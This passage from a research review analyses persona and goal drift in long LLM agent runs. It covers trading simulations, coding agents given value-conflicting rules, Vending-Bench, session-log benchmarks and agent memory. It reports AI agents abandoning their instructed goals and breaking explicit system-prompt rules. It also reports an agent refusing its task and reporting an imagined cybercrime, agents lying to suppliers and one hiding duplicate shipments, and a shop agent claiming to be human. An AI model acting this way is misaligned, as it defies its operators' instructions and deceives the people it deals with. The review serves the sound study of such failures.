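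The same materials could separate these two explanations. The models without a persona answered the same questions as the characters, so researchers could give a model with Lestat's system prompt the plain model's replies in place of its own, and compare it with a Lestat model that keeps its original replies. The user's questions and the subject would be identical, and the researchers could match the length. If earlier replies sustain the persona, the first model should be much less like Lestat. If only the subject and the length matter, the persona should have weakened about equally in both.

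The equivalent test for delusional conversations would replace the model's affirming replies with neutral ones and keep the user's messages. A second version would keep the affirming replies and make the user's later messages neutral. A correction that lasted in the first version but not the second would support Luthra's explanation.

### Which designs can detect a return

A falling average, like a stable one, can hide different patterns. The persona may fade gradually, disappear permanently, or come and go with increasingly long absences. To tell these patterns apart, researchers need to measure the same conversation several times, at intervals short enough to detect the persona's return.

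| Experiment | Measurements in one conversation | Returns it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A probe in each of eight rounds | Those within eight rounds |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | A rating of every reply, and test questions at ten points | Even brief ones from the ratings; the test questions can miss absences under about 11 rounds |
| *The Assistant Axis* | Position at every turn | Returns to the Assistant, but not every change between other personas |
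| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | Three ratings of all turns so far | Few, because old turns dominate each rating |
| *Prompting Against Persona Drift* | Seven ratings of separate four-turn segments | Those that last about four turns or more |
| *THEATRON* | An action on each of 102 days | Returns to an action, which alone does not identify a persona |

Most published results are averages, even where the design would allow more detail. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* gives enough data to separate upward from downward movement. In conversations with the short reminder on a fixed schedule, the score changed by 5.28 points from one rating to the next, ignoring direction, while the net fall was 2.66 points. Upward moves therefore averaged (5.28 − 2.66)/2 = 1.3 points per step and downward moves 4.0, so about a quarter of all movement was towards the original persona, even though the average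 declined steadily. Some of this upward movement followed directly from the reminders, and some may reflect what the student happened to talk about.

The ratings by Luz de Araujo and colleagues are probably the best existing material for estimating a return rate. The public data cover 224 dialogues (seven models, eight characters, two kinds of dialogue and two question orders), with more than 22,000 rated replies. Researchers could label each reply as in or out of character and count the moves into and out of character, separately for early and late rounds. The models ran at temperature 0, so the estimated probabilities of these moves would depend on the questions and their order, as in the study of refusals.

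## Experiments on goals in long agent runs

Goals can be easier to track than personas. If every action in a task serves either one goal or another, software can record which goal the agent pursued at each step, without needing a judge to rate its style. Most experiments of this kind last between 12 and about 75 steps, but one simulation lasts thousands.

### A fund with two incompatible goals

The first detailed test was the stock-trading simulation by Arike and colleagues, in which an agent manages a fund and trades once a quarter. The system prompt gives the agent a *system goal*, such as low emissions, while news and emails promote a *competing goal*, such as profit. In the paper's examples, clean companies grow by about 1% or 2% a quarter and polluters by about 9%, so no purchase serves both goals.

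In the pressure condition, which lasts 30 quarters, the agent reads about rivals that prospered after dropping environmental rules, and pension funds complain to it about poor returns. No message tells it to change its goal. Appeals to the agent's helpfulness worked better than blunt demands. Once the agent has drifted, news reports start to praise its new strategy, which probably makes a return to the original goal less likely than if the environment did not react to the change.

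In the goal-switching condition, the agent must first maximise profit until the fund reaches $5 billion, then minimise emissions and sell its polluting stocks. The profit phase lasts between 2 and 64 quarters, and the researchers score the ten quarters after it. Another condition combines goal switching with pressure.

Drift by action compares a test run with a baseline run without pressure or switching. Let α be the money that the agent puts into stocks serving the system goal in a quarter, and θ the money it has available. The share for the whole scored period is

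φ = Σα / Σθ,

and the score is φ(baseline) − φ(test), or zero if that is negative. If the agent invests 80% of its money in line with the system goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Drift by inaction uses ψ, the share of the final portfolio still in stocks bought for the temporary goal. Its score is ψ(test) − ψ(baseline), again with a minimum of zero.

Arike and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 random seeds. Setting negative scores to zero inflates this average slightly. For example, if chance alone made each difference +0.1 or −0.1 equally often, the average score would be 0.05 even with no drift.

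With a weak prompt that only stated the goal, the final scores under pressure were between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. A strong prompt, which told the agent that the stated goal was its only goal and that it should ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift.

With a score of 0.93, the agent must have given up on profit almost immediately rather than drifting gradually. The baseline share cannot exceed 100%, so at most 7% of the money went into profitable stocks, about what the agent would invest in two of the 30 quarters on a constant budget. The weak prompt included no instruction to ignore emissions, so the agent may have taken the emails as legitimate requests.

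The switching experiments always used the strong prompt, yet GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a 16-quarter profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had an action score above zero in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters. Across models, agents more often failed to sell the old stocks than bought the wrong new ones. The 20 runs at each length all continued the same recorded profit phase, so the 240 runs provide less evidence than 240 independent runs would. The runs can be used to estimate how often drift follows a particular history, but not how much drift varies between histories.

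At the end of each switching run, the researchers asked the agent to state its goal. The answers largely matched the trades, unlike the self-reports of the models that played people with ADHD. In one run, the question prompted GPT-4o to notice its polluting stocks and recommend selling them. A probe in the middle of a run could therefore cause the return to the original goal it was meant to detect.

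All four models date from 2024. The researchers advised against using these tests to compare newer models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored close to zero.

### Why a cumulative score hides switching

The action score adds up spending over the whole period, so the order of the spending doesn't affect it. Suppose three agents receive the same budget in each of 30 quarters and spend each quarter's budget entirely on one goal. In the baseline, they always serve the system goal. In the test, each serves the competing goal for six quarters.

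| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters off the system goal | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 | 11 to 16 | 25 to 30 |
| Drift score | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Departures per quarter on the goal | 6/23 = 26% | 1/23 = 4.3% | 1/24 = 4.2% |
| Returns per quarter off the goal | 6/6 = 100% | 1/6 = 17% | 0/5 = 0% |
| Long-run share off the goal, from these rates | 21% | 21% | 100% |

The rates exclude the last quarter because no quarter follows it. A and B have equal long-run shares, but B's absence lasts six times as long as each of A's, and C may never return. An agent that put a fifth of every quarter's budget into the wrong stocks would also score 0.2, without ever fully leaving its goal. Thirty quarters are far too few to estimate such rates reliably, but even in a much longer run, one could not work out the rates from a score of 0.2.

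The published curves show the score quarter by quarter, but each point is based on a running total. An agent that drifted for ten quarters and then returned to its goal for good would score 1.0 at quarter 10, 0.5 at quarter 20 and 0.33 at quarter 30, so its recovery would look like a slow improvement. Subtracting successive totals would give the quarterly spending of a single run, but the curves average all 20 runs.

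*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, found that a single outcome becomes less informative as the task gets longer, and that researchers are increasingly scoring individual steps instead.

### Context length or imitation

Longer profit phases led to more drift in the switching experiments. This could be because the system prompt was further back in the context, or because the context contained more examples of the agent pursuing profit. Arike and colleagues first replaced the profit phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. Most drift scores were much lower than with the real history and rose only slightly as the message got longer. The researchers then restored the user's messages and replaced everything the agent had done with sentences of random characters. Drift now increased with the number of these sentences.

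They conclude that imitation matters more than distance, though they call the evidence only suggestive. Across five lengths of the profit phase, each model's scores with the random sentences correlated with its original scores at 0.16 to 0.89, compared with −0.48 to 0.77 for the repeated token. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant. The test is also flawed as a measure of goal change, because an agent that copies random characters can't call its trading tools and so gets the maximum drift score without having adopted profit as its goal.

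Another test gives more convincing evidence of where the drift comes from. The researchers cleared the context after the profit phase but kept the portfolio, this time without applying pressure. Drift no longer rose with the length of that phase, so the growing portfolio was not the cause.

If agents do imitate their record, an agent that has been off its goal for 20 steps has more off-goal behavior to imitate than one that left a step ago, so it is less likely to return. A two-state chain with a fixed return rate would then underestimate how long the longest periods off the goal last.

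### Continuing another agent's drift

Arike and colleagues also swapped histories between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed some drift by action when it continued GPT-4o mini's profit phase, which it never did after its own. *Inherited Goal Drift* developed this into a larger experiment in March 2026, with models released in 2025 and usually ten seeds. It also introduced a score that can return to zero:

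*D*(*t*) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*S* − *M*) / *T*,

where *S* is the money in stocks that serve the system goal at quarter *t*, *M* the money in the other stocks, and *T* the total. The score is 0 if everything serves the system goal and 1 if nothing does and no cash is left. An agent that holds only cash scores 0.5, the same as one that splits its money evenly.

All the newer models stayed close to zero drift under 30 quarters of direct pressure, with a strong prompt to maximise profit. Each newer model then continued, for ten more quarters, one 30-quarter record in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually recognised the right goal but pursued it imperfectly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed it.

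A harder version gave the models a record in which GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary environmental goal for 32 quarters and then continued for ten more after it should have switched to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within the next ten quarters. Most of the others put each new budget into profitable stocks but kept the old environmental ones, so their purchases matched the profit goal while their portfolios did not. *Inherited Goal Drift* counts this as drift because the prompt explicitly told them to use the whole budget, including the stocks they already held. Labeling purchases and sales separately would be better for estimating the rate at which agents return to a goal, since a portfolio also reflects decisions made many quarters earlier.

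The prompt's wording also mattered. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently only if the prompt said that the budget included existing stocks. Some of the drift measured by the score is therefore probably a misunderstanding of the prompt.

In a third experiment, the agents continued their own history. They maximised profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers edited the system prompt to call for low emissions and ran ten more quarters. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models generally did switch. Agents almost always followed one goal completely, which supports treating the two goals as separate states. But an agent was counted as having switched only if its average score over all ten quarters was high enough, so one that switched late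 would be counted as failing to switch.

The same models recovered better in a simulated emergency room. They were instructed to put insured patients first, but were pressured by messages and patient deaths to put the sickest first. When they took over from a GPT-4o mini that had drifted under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Returning to the goal is hardly an improvement here, since it makes sicker patients wait. *Inherited Goal Drift* suggests that the models recovered better because the task is simpler. Recovery may also be easier because the agent sorts the whole queue again at every step, whereas the fund manager has to sell stocks to undo earlier mistakes. The rate at which a model returns to its goal in one task may not apply to another.

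### Coding agents told to act against a value

In the fund experiments, a model's own preferences might make one goal easier to abandon than the other. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested this by reversing the instruction. They gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in random order, with a rule in the system prompt that favoured one value over another:

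| Values | One rule | The opposite rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utility or privacy | Send raw user records | Anonymise all records |
| Convenience or security | Put test passwords in the code | Keep passwords out of the code |
| Efficiency or security | Rely on an earlier login check | Repeat the check for sensitive operations |

In half the conditions, the code contained comments with arguments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a warning that auditors had found a critical privacy breach. Each of three models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1) completed ten runs per condition. After every task, software checked whether the new code broke the rule.

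GPT-5 mini drifted most. When its rule favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, it broke the rule in all ten runs by the ninth task. A judge that counted only deliberate violations found a similar rise, starting from 0%. When told to send raw records, GPT-5 mini always complied if there were no comments, but almost never did if there were. Haiku also drifted towards privacy and security, but only when there were comments. Both models rarely broke rules that favoured privacy or security. Grok, however, sometimes exported names and email addresses despite being told to anonymise records, after reading comments that anonymisation made predictions less accurate.

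Some violations were probably mistakes. Even without comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok increasingly left out the test passwords they were supposed to include, and the judge found no sign that they did so on purpose. The software counts a missing password as a violation whether the agent omitted it on principle or forgot it.

In the tests on efficiency and security, one Grok run broke its rule at every task, and the other Grok runs never did. This pattern looks like lock-in, but a graph of averages would show only a constant violation rate of 10%, which could also come from ten runs that each broke the rule occasionally.

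#### Whether asymmetric drift implies an unequal long-run mixture

The drift rates in the two directions belong to two separate chains, because they come from agents with different instructions who also read different comments. Putting both rates into the two-state formula would wrongly treat them as one chain. For example, if agents told to favour efficiency switched to security with a 30% chance per task, and agents told to favour security switched to efficiency with a 3% chance, the formula would give security a long-run share of 0.30/(0.30 + 0.03), or 91%.

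The first group's long-run share of violations depends on how often those same agents return to efficiency. If they also return with a 30% chance, they break their rule half of the time in the long run. The second group also breaks its rule half of the time if its agents return with a 3% chance. A 12-task experiment would still show a strong asymmetry, because the first group would drift much faster.

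In the long run, a large share of GPT-5 mini's runs is nevertheless likely to have drifted from efficiency to security. If all ten runs broke the rule on every task from the ninth to the twelfth, none returned to it in 30 transitions between tasks, so the 95% upper bound on the return rate is about 10% per task. If each run had a constant 30% chance per task of starting to break the rule and never returned, all ten would be breaking it by the ninth task about half of the time. Rates of 30% and 10% give a long-run share of 75%, and a lower return rate would raise it. This would hold only while such comments kept appearing in the code, and the chance of starting to break the rule may rise as they accumulate.

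### A vending machine business

The fund and coding experiments are far too short for a rare event to occur. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) ran agents for up to 2,000 messages each, or about 25 million tokens in most runs. The agent starts with $500, buys drinks and snacks by email, stocks a simulated vending machine and pays a fee of $2 a day. It sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history but can keep notes.

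Every model had runs that derailed, typically after a small mistake. An agent would try to stock the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date and find that the goods had not arrived. It could have waited until later in the day, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, reported the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier a demand with a deadline of one second. An o3-mini agent spent about 1,300 messages describing its next action in words instead of calling the tool, until the run ended.

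It is debatable whether either case is goal drift. Sonnet did give up the goal of running the business, but it did so because it falsely believed the business had failed. The o3-mini agent kept stating the right action and may only have lost the ability to carry it out.

Recovery was rare. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared failure at message 245 and later began to narrate its own despair. Around message 1,081, it noticed from the date of an email that its products had arrived after it tried to stock them, and it started selling again. Sonnet kept refusing from message 391 until its run ended at message 1,076. Across these two runs and the o3-mini run, there was one recovery in roughly 2,800 derailed messages. This is not a fair estimate of the recovery rate because the researchers chose these cases for publication, but it shows that a test of a few hundred messages could easily make a derailment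 look permanent.

Backlund and Petersson also checked whether agents derail when their context fills up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after that point on average, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before it. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled and the day sales stopped was 0.17 (approximate 95% interval −0.56 to 0.75), which is weak evidence on its own. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see 60,000 tokens did worse than those that could see 10,000, so forgetting is unlikely to be the main cause of derailing. A small, constant chance of derailing at each step would also produce failures with no clear link to a full context.

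### Newer agents on the same task

A run in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, lasts a full simulated year, with 3,000 to 6,000 messages and an average of 60 to 100 million tokens of output. Suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, and the agents have better tools for notes and reminders than before. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of declining performance. According to Epoch AI's short description of the test, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, so even agents that stay coherent have much room to improve at business.

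The long derailments of 2025 thus no longer seem typical of the best models, but five runs are too few to estimate how rare they have become. Even if none of the five derailed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the derailment rate would be 45%.

The final balance is another cumulative score, and it can hide changes in character as well as switches between goals. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average balances of $9,235, $14,428 and $10,537, respectively, over six runs per model, and says that all three models lied to suppliers. On day 200 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its old prices were about 21% lower than they really were. The lie served the agent's goal of making money, so a measure of goal drift would not detect it.

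It may not be persona drift either. In another run, Opus 5.5 told a similar lie on day 6, so a long run was hardly necessary for it to become dishonest. Researchers would need to compare the number of lies per message to suppliers early and late in the year to find out whether lying becomes more common. Grok 4.7 is an interesting case because it wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, which it could reread later.

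### Data for a reanalysis

Saebo and colleagues released their agents' logs, which are the best published material for counting departures and returns. They tested three models on three pairs of values under four conditions, with ten runs of each combination. This gives 360 runs, with 4,320 tasks and up to 3,960 transitions. The random order of the tasks is a major advantage because it largely prevents a problem in the study of refusals, where similar neighbouring questions created much of the apparent carryover.

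Each model has at most 110 transitions per condition. Conditions in which a model nearly always or nearly never broke the rule would provide little more than upper bounds, so intermediate cases, such as Haiku's gradual drift from convenience to security, would be the most informative. The analysis would also need a separate state for tasks the agent refused, which Saebo and colleagues count as neither compliance nor violation.

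The code for both fund studies is also public, and *Inherited Goal Drift* already scores each quarter. Researchers could rerun the simulation with current models for several hundred quarters, label each quarter's purchases and sales, and remove the news that praises an agent for drifting. Starting half of the runs from a record of drift would give many more chances to observe a return from drift. For the vending machine, Backlund and Petersson plot individual runs of o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the balance curves for the current version are averages over runs. Neither shows what the agent did at each step, so a similar analysis would need the complete message logs. Software could then label long stretches without orders, restocking or price changes as derailed, and people could check whether the agent was only waiting for a delivery.

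## Evidence from recorded coding sessions and deployed systems

Developers run coding agents for thousands of steps at a time, producing logs longer than those from almost any experiment on drift. ContextEcho, a benchmark by Ding and colleagues, uses such logs to test whether a model's manner changes after a long session. Companies that run agents and chatbots have reported larger changes, but they usually don't say how many conversations showed no change.

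### Questioning a copy of a session

Twenty-nine people donated the 57 sessions from their own work with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. The sessions contain between 28 and 2,484 user turns, and most are software development. The researchers studied the session with 9,643 agent steps most closely.

Ding and colleagues copy the context at a chosen step, add one question to the copy, save the answer and discard the copy, so that the question doesn't disturb the agent's work. Because the sessions are recordings, the researchers can do this at any step and with any model.

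The 25 questions range from "Who are you?" to "Are we friends?", and the main results use five about coding, such as whether the model ever gets tired of helping with bugs. As described earlier, a judge scores the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3, and filler of the same length serves as the control. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, does not know which context came before each answer. The *drift gap* is

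Δ = average over the questions of (mean score after filler − mean score after the real session).

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, a gap of 0.83.

A model can have a gap near zero and still not sound like an assistant. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.93 after the real session and 0.88 after filler, so it talked freely about its preferences even without the real session. GPT-4o had a larger gap, 0.38, but still scored 2.57 after the real session.

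The filler control also removes part of the change that a user would notice. In a separate comparison, real sessions lowered the score by 0.20 relative to filler and by 0.68 relative to an empty context, so filler alone seems to account for about 70% of the difference from an empty context.

### How much the models changed

Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from ten organisations on the closely studied session, nearly all at 12 points. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 models and ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 1.00 for Kimi K2.6, which they tested at only one point. Neither a model's developer nor whether it reasons before answering predicted the size of its gap.

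The size of the gap depended strongly on the type of question. Across six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.63 for questions about the model's relationship with the user, 0.61 for the coding questions and about 0.4 for preferences and experiences, but only 0.09 for explicit identity. After thousands of steps, the models' answers still identified them as AI systems but were more likely to name a favourite language or call the user a friend. Answers to factual questions such as "What is 7 times 8?" did not change.

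In one test, the researchers asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting, and software checked the reply, so no judge was needed. Across three sessions, four Claude models followed this instruction 18 to 53 percentage points less often after the real session than after filler. When the instruction specified the exact output, the one model they tested followed it equally well after the real session and after filler.

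The researchers then ran Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions and found an average gap of 0.165. They tested other recent models on ten of the sessions, including three in September 2026:

| Model | Tested | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 1.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | 0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.16 |
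| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 0.01 |

Opus 5 had a positive gap in all ten sessions and GPT-6 in four. Opus 4.8 barely drifted, while Opus 5 drifted more than any other model in the table, so an estimate for one model may not apply to later models in the same family.

### Early drift without accumulation

Drift usually appeared early. In the closely studied session, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five steps but reached 0.68 by step 25. Across all 57 sessions, Sonnet 5's gap was 0.04 smaller in the last third of a session than in the first (95% interval 0.002 to 0.078).

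However, the method makes a flat result more likely. In the main tests, the models read only about 30,000 characters, presumably the latest part of the session, so a copy from step 9,000 contained no more text than one from step 1,000. With the full text, the gap changed by 0.01 from start to end, but the 95% interval ran from −0.17 to 0.18, which is wide enough to include an increase as large as Sonnet 5's whole average gap.

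Unrelated sessions and shuffled text shifted the answers about as much as the real session (the average differences were below 0.02). The models therefore seem to respond to the general kind of text in their context, and the events of a particular session seem to matter little. This would explain why the shift appears early and does not grow, since one page of a coding session already shows what kind of text it is.

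The experiment also leaves out the mechanism that could make drift build up. The researchers discarded each answer, so one odd answer could not make later odd answers more likely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently wrote the closely studied session, so the other 22 models were reading another model's words and may have imitated its manner, much as trading agents continued a weaker agent's goal drift. Ding and colleagues say that drift in a model's own session remains untested for all 23 models. Each score comes from a separate response to a fixed text, so the scores can't be used to estimate the chances of leaving and returning.

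### What compaction changes

The 57 sessions contain 169 compactions. On average, the gap was 0.03 smaller after a compaction than before it, with a 95% interval from 0.074 smaller to 0.019 larger. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any change within 0.08 as negligible and concluded that compaction neither resets nor amplifies drift.

The data rule out a complete reset on average, which would have lowered the gap by about 0.165. But compaction might still remove almost half of the drift, since a reduction of 0.074 would be 45% of it. Large increases and decreases could also cancel out in the average. In the closely studied session, where gaps were larger, the drift of four Claude models rose about as often as it fell over the first five compactions.

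An agent may lose its plan in a compaction even if its manner survives. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) restarted a recorded session many times from the moment before its first compaction. A user had asked the agent, which ran on Qwen3.8-27B, to remove stray line breaks from text copied from a terminal. The agent had decided to change the terminal's normal copy function but had not yet written the code.

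Without compaction, the agent carried out this plan in all 15 runs. With the software's default summary, it did so in only 13 of 35, and in most of the runs where it abandoned the plan, it wrongly concluded that the plan was impossible. A method that kept the user's messages and the agent's visible prose word for word raised the number to 24 of 35. With GPT-6.1 Terra, the agent kept the plan in none of 20 runs after a default summary, compared with 14 of 20 under a version of the word-for-word method.

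The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which the default summariser does not receive. It lost its plan but kept its goal, so this is not goal drift. Woolford and Suzuki chose this session because the agent had lost its plan, so 22 losses in 35 runs is not a typical rate. The result does show that a single compaction can be far more disruptive than an ordinary step. A Markov chain with the same switching probabilities at every step would not capture this difference.

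### A short exchange that restores the expected manner

Ding and colleagues also tried to reverse the drift by inserting a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens, which they call an anchor. It reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then demonstrates a one-line command. In ten sessions, the anchor raised Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91, and the score was still close to 3 after another 100 messages of the recorded session. The effect of the reminders given to the simulated student with ADHD faded much faster, but the software deleted those reminders after one reply and kept the anchor in the context.

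Part of the improvement did not depend on the reminder's content. An exchange of the same form about unit conversions raised the score to 2.00, a gain about a third as large as the anchor's. On strict formatting tasks scored without a judge, the pass rate was 90.2% with the anchor, 89.4% with the unit-conversion exchange, and 82.1% with no exchange.

The rest of the gain may come from giving the model the answers, since it reads a denial of having preferences in the reminder and is then asked about its preferences. The anchor also raised Opus 4.1's score to 2.77, compared with 0.88 after filler. The anchor therefore seems to make the model respond in a certain manner, whether or not it did so before the session.

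### Disagreement between judges

Five judges from different model families scored Sonnet 5's answers and disagreed on whether it had drifted. The average gap ranged from −0.116 with a GPT judge to 0.166 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where a negative gap means Sonnet 5 sounded more like an assistant after the real session. The consensus of all five was 0.037, about 1% of the scale.

This also weakens the results on compaction and on drift over time across the 57 sessions, because they concern the same small effect in Sonnet 5 and use the Claude judge. Sonnet 5 hardly drifts, so it is a poor choice for testing whether compaction resets drift. Repeating the analysis with Opus 5 would be much more informative.

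Judges agree better when the drift is large. For Haiku 4.5 in the closely studied session, the gap was 0.90 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge and 0.82 with GPT-5. An earlier check with only five answers per context had given −0.20 under GPT-5, so some apparent disagreements came from small samples. Under every judge, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only judge for the September results. Opus 5's gap of 1.20 is large enough that it probably does drift, but another judge might give a much higher or lower figure.

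### Why another study found stable coding conversations

In *The Assistant Axis*, three open models stayed close to the Assistant persona throughout simulated coding conversations of up to 15 turns. Ding and colleagues say they extended that study to much longer sessions and found the opposite. But session length is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, since some of their models drifted within 25 steps.

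A better explanation is that the studies measured models at different moments. *The Assistant Axis* measured a model's internal activity while it answered coding requests, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask personal questions. A model can write code like a neutral assistant and still name a favourite language when asked.

One measure can also change without the other. After a coding session, Ding and colleagues pushed the internal activity of Qwen3-32B back towards the Assistant end of the axis. The activity moved as intended, but the judge's score did not recover.

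*The Assistant Axis* also reports that the user's latest message predicts a model's position on the axis well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but predicts the change from its previous position poorly (0.10). The researchers conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on the previous position, which would mean that carryover is weak. But messages within a conversation tend to resemble each other, so the latest message's predictive power could partly reflect the influence of earlier ones. This is another reason to test conversations that change subject halfway.

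### Episodes in deployed systems

The shop agent's claim to be human was a larger change than the drift in the coding sessions, where explicit identity barely changed. The agent later went back to its job, so the chances of leaving its role and of returning to it were both above zero in that set-up.

The agent's recovery may have depended on luck. According to Anthropic, noticing that it was April Fool's Day seemed to give the agent a way out. On another date it might have taken longer to recover. Anthropic also says the set-up was somewhat deceptive, for instance because the agent was using Slack when its instructions described email, but does not know whether this contributed to the episode.

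One episode in a month is weak evidence of how often such episodes occur. If they occur at random at a constant rate, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about one every five days to one every 40 months. Anthropic warns against predicting an economy full of such identity crises from this example.

In the second phase of the project, Anthropic gave the shop agent a manager, another agent running on the same model. Employees sometimes found in the morning that the two had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". This resembles the bliss conversations in self-play, although here both agents had a business to run. They kept running it for months, so they presumably returned to work each time. Stronger prompts later made these conversations less frequent. Anthropic does not report how many nights they occurred.

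OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI can examine conversations that outsiders can't, and it has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product, so this is good evidence that the problem occurs. But OpenAI does not say in the statement how often it occurs, after how many messages, or whether the safeguards recover later in the same conversation.

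OpenAI's later figures don't provide a rate either. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour, but did not state the starting level. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* mentions a reliability of over 95% in longer, more challenging conversations. If 95% applied to each reply independently, a conversation with 50 such replies would have a 92% chance of containing at least one failure. If it applied to whole conversations, the chance would be 5%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built such tests around cases its models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further updates for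 risks that emerge over time.

We can't calculate a rate from published episodes without knowing how many rollouts went normally. Ten episodes could come from ten agents or from ten thousand, and people are much more likely to write about an agent that behaves strangely than about one that does its job. This selection bias is probably weaker for the shop, since Anthropic set it up as an experiment and would likely have reported on it anyway.

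### Sessions with a known total

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 projects whose developers had made their logs public. They used a language model to identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work.

Few of these episodes are clearly drift. The most common type, at 38%, was breaking an explicit instruction, which an agent can do on its first turn. The researchers attributed only 4.3% of episodes to an agent losing earlier context. The study counts only problems that developers mentioned, so it misses silent failures.

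The logs also provide little evidence about recovery. Only 9.3% of episodes had a visible resolution, and the agent corrected itself without a further objection in 3% of those. The 3% figure can't be used as a return rate, because an agent that noticed its mistake before the developer commented would rarely appear in the data.

The study does report transition rates between consecutive sessions in the same project. The next session had at least one such episode 51.9% of the time after a session with one, and 33.6% of the time after a session without one. The two-state formula puts the long-run share of sessions with an episode at 0.336/(0.336 + 0.481), or 41%.

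As with pooled rollouts, this pattern can arise without any carryover from one session to the next. Suppose half of all sessions belong to projects where 20% of sessions go wrong, half belong to projects where 62% do, and each session is independent of the one before. The pooled figures would then be 52% and 34%, almost exactly what Tang and colleagues found. Some projects may be harder, or have developers who complain more. The researchers have released their session labels, so anyone could apply the shuffling check to the sessions within each project.

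## Memory that carries over between sessions

An agent's context normally disappears when a session ends. Many agents therefore keep a *memory*, a store of notes, summaries or past actions outside the context that later sessions can read. Chen and colleagues point out that memory is independent of context length, since a model with a very long context may still start every session with no record of earlier ones. Memory lets an agent's current persona depend on what it wrote weeks ago, so a chain with fixed switching probabilities may no longer describe how the persona changes.

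### How an agent writes, retrieves and edits memories

The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a loop. At each step, the software retrieves records relevant to the current input. The model acts on the input, the records and its goals, and the software then updates the memory with what happened. Because the model's actions affect what is stored, one bad entry can affect many later steps.

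Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, list adding, updating and deleting records as separate operations, which some agents learn to choose between through reinforcement learning. An agent may also replace a detailed record with a short summary, and repeated summarising can gradually distort a fact. Some systems let old records fade. One formula that Lam and colleagues quote gives each record the weight

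exp(−(*t*/η)^*k*),

where *t* is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the record, η sets how fast records fade and *k* sets the shape of the decline. With *k* = 1 and η = 30 days, a record that the agent hasn't used for 90 days keeps 5% of its weight. Using a record resets the clock. A persona whose records come up often therefore keeps them fresh while the records of other personas fade.

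Memory can affect the long-run mixture in three ways, which call for different tests:

| Effect | What happens to the switching chances | Long-run mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from stored content | They change once, when the content enters the memory | Still fixed, but different from before |
| Feedback from the agent's own records | They keep changing as records accumulate | May differ between identical agents, or take extremely long to appear |
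| Lost instruction | They change when the instruction disappears | That of an agent without the instruction |

### An urn of memories

The simplest model of feedback is a Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. Suppose an agent's memory begins with one record of the Assistant persona and one of another persona. In each session the agent retrieves one record at random, adopts its persona, and adds a new record of the same kind. If the agent adopts the other persona in the first session, the chance that it adopts that persona in the second rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

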